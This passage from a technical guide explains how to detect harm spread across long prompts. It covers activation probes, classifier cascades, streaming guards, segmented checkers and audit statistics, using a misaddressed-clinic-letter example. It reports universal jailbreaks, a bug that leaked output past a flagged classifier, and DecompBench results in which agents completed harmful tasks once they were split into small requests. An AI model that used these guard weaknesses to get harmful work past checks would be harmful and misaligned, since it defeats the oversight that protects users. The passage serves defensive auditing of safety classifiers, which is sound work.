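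In the reward program, no attack got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But a footnote in the paper reports that expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most questions in a field, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find such an attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The same caution applies to the final system, for which Anthropic also reports no universal jailbreak.

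### Probes on the assistant's activations

The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple kind of probe. The assistant's internal states, or activations, are long lists of numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the activations at token t, w contains the weights, and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

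Probes are attractive for detecting distributed harm because the assistant's activations can depend on all the text so far. When the assistant writes Ben's name on the envelope, its activations may contain information about both the mailing list and the note. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Anthropic trained its probe to detect help with weapons, so that probe would be no use to the clinic.

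One token can get a high score by accident, so Anthropic averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose a score above zero counts as harmful. If 15 tokens in a 16-token window score −4 and one scores +12, the average is −3 and the probe raises no alarm. If all 16 score +2, the average is +2 and the probe raises an alarm. In tests, windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. An alarm at any point stops the response, so the rule in effect uses the maximum of these averages over the whole exchange.

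Training is harder because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless words. If every position counted equally, training would push the score for that shared beginning towards a 50% chance of harm. Anthropic instead weights each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), with τ set to 1, so a position with an average of +2 counts about 400 times as much as one at −4. The probe is therefore penalized little for giving the shared beginning a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. A privacy probe trained this way could treat the clinic's note as harmless and still flag the envelope.

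On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two made fairly different errors, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. But the researchers cut these exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, a fifth of the length of the clinic's bundle, so the results don't show how well the probe works on longer inputs.

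### The final system and its flag rate

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system decides whether to block based on a combined score, which is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. It uses about a fortieth as much computation as the original exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

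Before letting the system block anything, Anthropic tested it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries. In the paper, this figure is the share of all queries refused, which may include harmful ones, although Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries in its summary. Anthropic also reports there that the rate is 87% lower than before, but that comparison relies on the 0.38 points from the first paper, which tested different classifiers on different traffic. The old design, as rebuilt for the new study, refused 0.073%, so the reduction from that baseline is about a third. The exchange classifier alone refused even less, at 0.038%.

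A low flag rate makes the system practical, but it doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the month's traffic contained.

### Pooling scores over very long inputs

Google DeepMind's tests of probes for Gemini, described earlier, cover the prompt lengths missing from Anthropic's tests. How a probe pooled its token scores made a large difference there.

Like Anthropic's probe, one that Kramár and colleagues tested takes a running average of the scores and keeps the highest value. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about computer security. These figures don't directly predict how Anthropic's probe would perform, because the DeepMind probe gives half the weight to the newest token, so it smooths much less than a 16-token window, and it wasn't trained with Anthropic's weighting.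 But they show that a developer should test any pooling rule on harmless text of the length it will process in use.

Activations also change with length. Ronchetti compared new harmless inputs with short harmless examples in one model. The average similarity of their activations was 0.84 for short inputs and 0.26 for those over 1,000 tokens, where 1 means that two sets of activations point in the same direction. If a probe is trained only on short text, a long prompt may therefore produce activations unlike those in its training data, even when the content is ordinary.

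The DeepMind tests also include conversations that begin innocently or ambiguously and become explicitly malicious over several turns. The probe the researchers selected for further work missed 26% of these, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text. Only 41 of the probe's 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind, so training on more of them might help. But because these conversations become openly malicious, they don't test whether a probe can connect parts that are each harmless on their own.

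Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a larger model, but their probe can also block a prompt without the larger model checking it. The probe clears prompts it scores very low, blocks those it scores very high, and sends the rest to Gemini. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports a combination that made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. When harm is distributed across a prompt, the danger in both companies' designs is that the first score will be low and the prompt will pass without further checks.

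Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. The paper studies only prompts and leaves probes on the model's responses for future work. It is useful evidence on how to pool scores, but it doesn't test whether a response brings together harm scattered across the prompt.

### Access and timing

A company that buys access to an assistant usually receives its text but not its activations, so it can run an exchange classifier but not a probe. A service that receives only prompts can run neither. Probes are also specific to one model, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points to work on how they become less reliable when the developer updates that model. The paper also cites a case where a near-perfect AUC of 0.998 did not show that a monitor had identified malicious content. Before relying on a probe, the clinic would need to test it on bundles that differ only in who receives which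 results.

Checking the response also can't begin until the assistant has written some of it. If the application displays text as the assistant writes it, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the classifier flags it. Software errors can make this worse. Sharma and colleagues report that, during tests of its first system, Anthropic discovered a bug that let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. That is about 500 characters, which is easily enough to reveal a person's name and diagnosis.

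Some systems try to stop a harmful response before it is complete. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks a response sentence by sentence while a buffer holds back the text. Compared with waiting for the full response, this avoided an average of 64 to 451 tokens of unsafe output, depending on the benchmark. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates from a partial response how harmful the likely continuations are. This allows an earlier warning but loses some of the advantage of checking responses, because the guard again has to predict how the assistant will combine the parts.

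Frequent checks create more chances for error. *Kelp* (2025) describes a guard that checks a response token by token and notes that a single false positive halts the response. As with segments, a threshold that works for short responses may be too low for long ones.

The clinic doesn't need to show its letters as the assistant writes them, so it can hold each one until the check is finished. If the assistant controls the printer directly, the check has to come before the print command.

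An exchange classifier can still miss harm if the response is only one part of a larger plan. Suppose the clinic sends the letters in one request and only the mailing list in another. The assistant answers the second request by printing an address label for letter 14 with Ben's name on it. Neither the prompt nor the response mentions Anna, so the exchange contains no evidence of a breach. The harm happens later, when a staff member puts Anna's results in the envelope addressed to Ben.

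## Testing a segmented checker for distributed harm

None of the published tests described so far measures how well a checker connects two harmless facts that are far apart in a long prompt. Chen and colleagues kept each harmful passage in one piece, and most transcripts in the Oxford benchmark are only a few pages long. An auditor who wants to know whether a checker would catch Ben's letter therefore has to build a new test.

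### Matched versions of each case

The auditor starts with one breach and writes several versions of the bundle around it. All versions have the same length and the same surrounding letters, so neither can explain a difference in the verdicts.

| Version | In the clinic's bundle | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in one segment | "Send Anna's medical results to Ben" | The guard misses even explicit harm |
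| Harm across a cut | A longer passage with the same instruction, divided between segments | The cut hid the harm |
| Harm in distant segments | The note near token 8,000 and Ben's entry near token 71,000 | The checker doesn't connect the two |
| Harmless control | The same notes and entries, paired so that the names match | The checker reacts to one part alone |

If 512-token segments overlap by half, the divided passage has to be longer than the guaranteed 257 tokens.

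The controls need the most care. A good model for them is the dataset of 10,000 memes in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which was built to test whether classifiers use image and text together. In the paper's example, the caption "love the way you smell today" and a picture of a skunk are each harmless, but together they are an insult. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a new image or caption that made it harmless, such as a picture of roses in place of the skunk.

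A classifier that judged only the text got 62.8% of the test memes right. Averaging its score with that of an image classifier, which was also weak by itself, raised this to only 63.2%. The best model that processed text and image together got 69.5%, and people got 84.7%. The models are old, but the comparison still shows how little accuracy a second, separate score can add.

A sum of separate scores could still sort the insult and its two controls correctly, just as it could when the breach needed only Anna's results and an instruction to copy every letter to Ben. The clinic's auditor can rule this out by testing all four pairings of Anna and Ben, two harmful and two harmless, so that each version of the note and each version of the list entry appears once in a harmful bundle and once in a harmless one.

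The best score for this test is the share of groups in which the checker gets all four verdicts right. As the letters proof showed, a monotone merge of separate scores can never get all four right if the guard always gives the same text the same score. Random guessing would do so in one group out of 16. The auditor should choose names with the same number of tokens, since a longer name would shift every later cut.

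A checker could also pass by flagging any bundle in which the two names differ. To rule this out, the auditor can add a control in which Ben is Anna's legal guardian and is entitled to her results.

### Checking that each part is harmless

If one part looks harmful by itself, a checker can flag a prompt whose parts are far apart without connecting them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows one way to check for this problem. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each designed to require several dependent steps. A language model split the tasks into 1,522 requests, an average of six per task.

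The researchers then gave each request to three guard models that had not been used to build the benchmark. They received neither the full task nor the neighbouring requests. On average, the guards labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the requests harmless. One person also judged a random sample of 150 requests and agreed with the guards on 94.7% to 98.7% of them, depending on the guard.

The check is useful but incomplete. Each guard flagged roughly 40 to 55 requests. If each came from a different task, up to about a fifth of the tasks would have a part that a guard could catch without seeing the rest. The reported results cover all 253 tasks, so an auditor who uses this method should report tasks with a flagged part separately. A "harmless" label can also mean that the guard missed harmful content. Llama Guard 4, one of the three guards, missed almost half of the harmful passages in even the shortest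 *LongGuard* texts.

People should therefore read each part without seeing the rest of the case, ideally with two people per part. They can also replace one part and check whether the harm remains. Kiela and colleagues found that if no new caption can make a meme harmless, the image is hateful by itself. In the clinic's case, changing either the note or the list entry should remove the breach. If the breach remains, the harm does not depend on the pairing.

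The auditor shouldn't use the checker under test to select the parts. If the auditor keeps only segments that the checker passes, the any-segment rule will miss every harmful case, however good the guard is.

### Results from DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues gave each task to seven agents in two ways, as a single request and as a series of smaller ones. They cleared the conversation between the smaller requests, so an agent could not recall what it had already done, although its changes to files and databases remained. Software or a language model then checked whether the agent had produced every required result. These are the figures for five of the agents:

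| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refuses any of its requests, which is the any-segment rule applied to refusals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about one in six tasks, even though they had about six chances to refuse each one. When agents failed to finish a split task, it was usually because they made an error using the software, not because they refused. More capable agents may therefore complete more of these tasks unless they also refuse more.

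The experiment tested the agents' own refusals, without a guard model checking their inputs. It also had no harmless tasks, so an agent that refused everything would have looked perfectly safe. An auditor can reuse the comparison between whole and split tasks but has to add harmless tasks split in the same way.

### AprielGuard's long-context benchmark

Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, tested ServiceNow's eight-billion-parameter guard on 282 long inputs. They started with harmless material, such as retrieved documents, long conversations and incident reports, and inserted harmful content or attacks at different positions. In an incident report, for example, they might insert it in the case description or a comment. Of the 282 inputs, 164 have 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 39 have 16,000 to 24,000, and 79 have 24,000 to 32,000.

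| Task | Reasoning | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Off | 96% | 1% | 0.97 |
| Harmful content | On | 78% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Attacks on the assistant | Off | 98% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Attacks on the assistant | On | 94% | 10% | 0.94 |

The paper's text gives a score of 0.91 for attacks checked without reasoning, but its results table gives 0.95, which matches the reported precision and recall. The guard missed far more harmful content when asked to write out its reasoning, so an auditor should test a guard in the mode the service will use.

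The realistic documents are a strength, and the results are much better than most guards achieved in *LongGuard*, though on different texts. The paper also claims that the test covers harm spread across several references, but it gives only overall scores, with no separate figures for these cases or for different lengths or distances. Many of the inserted passages, such as statements that break a policy, are harmful by themselves. The scores are therefore evidence about finding harm in long text, but not much evidence about detecting harm that arises only when harmless parts are combined.

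### Recall by length and distance

Before measuring recall, the auditor should set the threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate per prompt, such as 1%, on a separate set of harmless prompts. Otherwise, a checker can appear to improve on long prompts only because it flags more of them, harmful or not.

Many tests make a prompt longer by moving its relevant parts further apart, which mixes the effects of length and distance. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) isolated distance by holding the length at about 32,000 tokens. They spread ten relevant pieces over the prompt at 16 levels of spacing and chose the first piece's position at random. On programming tasks, performance varied by 20% to 30% with the spacing. On retrieval tasks, it fell sharply at first and then more slowly as the spacing grew. The models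 date from 2024, so the design is more useful today than the scores. *Lost-in-Distance* (2024) also found that the distance between two facts affects tasks that join them, beyond the effect of each fact's position.

Evenly spaced levels would miss the most informative distances for a segmented checker. In a 100,000-token prompt, the second of 16 levels would already put two parts about 6,700 tokens apart. With 512-token segments and half overlap, the important changes happen much earlier:

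| Tokens from the start of one part to the end of the other | Chance that one segment contains both |
|---|---|
| 257 or fewer | 100% |
| 300 | 83% |
| 400 | 44% |
| 500 | 5% |
| More than 512 | 0% |

If recall follows this curve, the checker catches the harm only when both parts fall in the same segment. A checker that retains information from earlier segments should show no sudden drop in recall at 512 tokens.

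The surrounding text also affects how well the checker does. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models did worse on longer inputs even when they could retrieve all the evidence exactly. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss in long-context retrieval to competing passages that resemble the right one. The clinic's bundle has hundreds of similar passages, because every letter has a number and a recipient. The auditor should therefore vary the number of similar entries while keeping the length fixed. Padding the test with encyclopedia articles, which don't resemble the letters, would probably make the checker look better than it is.

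### False alarms, cost and delay

Measuring false alarms requires real long documents of the kinds the service receives, with the rate reported for each type. Results from Kasundra and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of short text may not predict the false-alarm rate on long documents. They ran Prompt Guard 2 in overlapping segments and kept the highest score. On public tests of attacks, it flagged 17% of harmless inputs. On their own test of AI agents' work, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, it flagged 71% of harmless inputs, nearly the same as the 75% of attacks it caught. The tests differ in content as well as length, so length may not explain the whole increase.

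Malformed outputs should have their own column because they need a different fix than verdicts that are well formed but wrong. They explained part of WildGuard's collapse in *LongGuard*.

The auditor should also record the number of calls, the total tokens processed, the typical delay, and the delay that only 5% of prompts exceed. If checking a prompt takes 390 calls, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 32% of prompts will have at least one failed call. The test has to include such failures to show whether the software lets those prompts through. For a sequential monitor, the auditor should also record whether the first flag falls in the harm window described earlier.

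### Finding the cause of a miss

Three comparisons help to locate a fault. The simplest is to give the same guard the harmful case in different forms:

1. Put the note and the list entry together in one short prompt. If the guard misses the breach here, splitting isn't the problem.
2. Give the guard the full bundle without splitting it, if its window is long enough. A miss here, after success on the short prompt, points to length, dilution or competing entries.
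3. Run the split version. If only this one fails, the separation of the parts is the likely cause.

A second comparison moves the cuts between segments while keeping the text the same. If segments start every 256 tokens, the auditor can shift the starting points by 0, 64, 128 and 192 tokens, adding a short segment to cover the beginning. If the checker catches a harmful bundle at some offsets and misses it at others, its verdict depends on where the cuts fall. If the verdict on a harmless bundle changes, that suggests some fragments look harmful without their context.

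The third comparison exchanges segments between prompts. A checker whose verdict never depends on which segments appear together cannot be detecting joint meaning. To measure that dependence, the auditor can use the interaction, a standard quantity for two-by-two experiments. In the clinic's case, it is half the difference between the total score of the two harmful pairings and that of the two harmless ones:

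interaction = ½ (Anna–Ben + Ben–Anna − Anna–Anna − Ben–Ben)

With the sums from the letters proof, the interaction is ½ (0.40 + 0.35 − 0.45 − 0.30), which is zero. A better checker that scored the harmful pairings 0.90 and 0.85 and the harmless ones 0.10 and 0.15 would have an interaction of 0.75.

A test that exchanges only one part can mislead. Suppose a checker flags every bundle that has Ben on the mailing list. If Anna's results are addressed to Ben instead of Anna, the verdict changes from safe to unsafe, which looks like success, but the checker would also flag Ben's own letter. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, use all four combinations for this reason. They tested models that process images and sound, and found that the image changed answers to questions about the sound roughly as much as the sound did. This fault is hidden in ordinary clips because picture and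 sound usually agree.

With many notes and list entries, the auditor can score every combination. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, turn such a grid into a version of the checker with the interaction removed:

score without interaction = average for this note + average for this entry − overall average

For the better checker above, all four pairings then score between 0.475 and 0.525, and Anna–Ben gets the same score as the harmless Ben–Ben. If removing the interaction doesn't reduce accuracy, the checker did not need to connect the parts to pass the test. On artificial data that required a connection, removing the interaction lowered one neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. On many of the seven ordinary image-and-text tasks in the study, it lowered accuracy little or not at all, even for models capable of using the interaction,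 so good accuracy on ordinary data is weak evidence that a model reads the parts together.

A non-zero interaction doesn't prove that the guard considered the segments together, either. Suppose the note and the entry each score 0.30 with Anna's name and 0.10 with Ben's, and the merging rule takes the maximum. The three pairings that include Anna score 0.30 and Ben–Ben scores 0.10, so the interaction is 0.10 even though the guard judged every segment separately. The checker still can't get all four verdicts right, so the score for getting all four right should be the deciding measure.

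| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the parts even together in a short prompt | The guard doesn't know the policy or can't apply it | A different guard, further training or an explicit rule |
| Catches the short prompt but misses the unsplit bundle | Dilution, length or competing entries | Splitting for harm in one place; extracted facts for harm in several |
| Catches a harmful passage only at some cut positions | A cut divides the passage | More overlap, or cuts at natural boundaries |
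| Recall falls to zero once the parts can't share a segment | Separate verdicts | Hierarchical analysis, a sequential monitor or an exchange classifier |
| Recall falls gradually with distance | Evidence is lost or hard to match | Records with fixed fields, and fewer rewrites |
| Flags harmless pairings along with harmful ones | The checker reacts to one name or topic | A check that compares the parts; a new threshold won't help |
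| False alarms rise with prompt length | A threshold chosen on short prompts | A threshold chosen on whole long prompts |
| Harmless verdicts change when the cuts move | Fragments lose their context | A second check that includes neighbouring segments |

These are starting points, and a checker can have several faults at once. The auditor should rerun every version after each repair, because increasing the overlap between segments, for example, may keep a passage from being divided but also raise the false-positive rate.

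### How many cases to test

Suppose a checker misses a share p of harmful cases. The chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 cases and no misses, the limit is about 1%. One miss raises it to about 1.6%, and the auditor would then need roughly 475 cases to support the 1% claim. With 50 cases and no misses, the limit is 5.8%. Fifty cases are enough to find a distance at which recall drops sharply, so an auditor can explore with small groups and save the large ones for the settings that matter most.

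The cases also have to be independent. If an auditor writes ten breaches and makes 30 versions of each by changing names, the checker may treat all 30 alike. In the worst case, the test has only ten independent results, and even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. DecompBench has a milder form of this problem, since its 253 tasks come from 101 handwritten templates. A perfect score would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 1.2% if the tasks were independent, but at 2.9% if each template counted only once.

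Comparing two checkers takes fewer cases if both judge the same ones. Suppose they disagree on 14 harmful cases, and the new checker catches 12 of these while the old one catches the other 2. If the checkers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. The cases on which they agree don't affect this calculation.

These limits apply only to cases like those tested. Results from three hundred misaddressed letters can't be used to estimate how well the checker detects harm split into seven parts, or a breach that depends on an instruction elsewhere in the prompt.

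### Adversaries who adapt

The calculation also assumes that harmful prompts arrive at random, but an adversary can keep trying until one passes. If a checker misses 1% of cases and each attempt is independent, an adversary has a 63% chance of getting at least one prompt through in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. A checker with that miss rate could still get a perfect score on a 300-case audit and then fail against someone who makes 300 attempts. An adversary who learns from each blocked attempt should need fewer.

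A fixed test set also becomes easier over time, because developers adjust their checkers until they pass it. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), later test sets in the Hateful Memes competition included new harmless controls chosen because a particular model had misclassified them, which partly addressed this problem. An auditor can add both harmful and harmless cases of this kind after each round and keep some of them secret from the developer. The auditor needs to report results on these cases separately, because cases chosen for causing errors can't be used to estimate the ordinary error rate.

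Kothamasu and colleagues acknowledge that DecompBench may not capture all real attackers' behaviour. Its split tasks come from one language model with one set of instructions, and nobody revised them after a refusal. Testing against an adaptive adversary requires people or software that can respond to the checker's verdicts. The auditor should report how many attempts they made, how long they worked and what feedback they received, because finding no successful attack in ten hours supports a much weaker claim than finding none in 1,000 hours.
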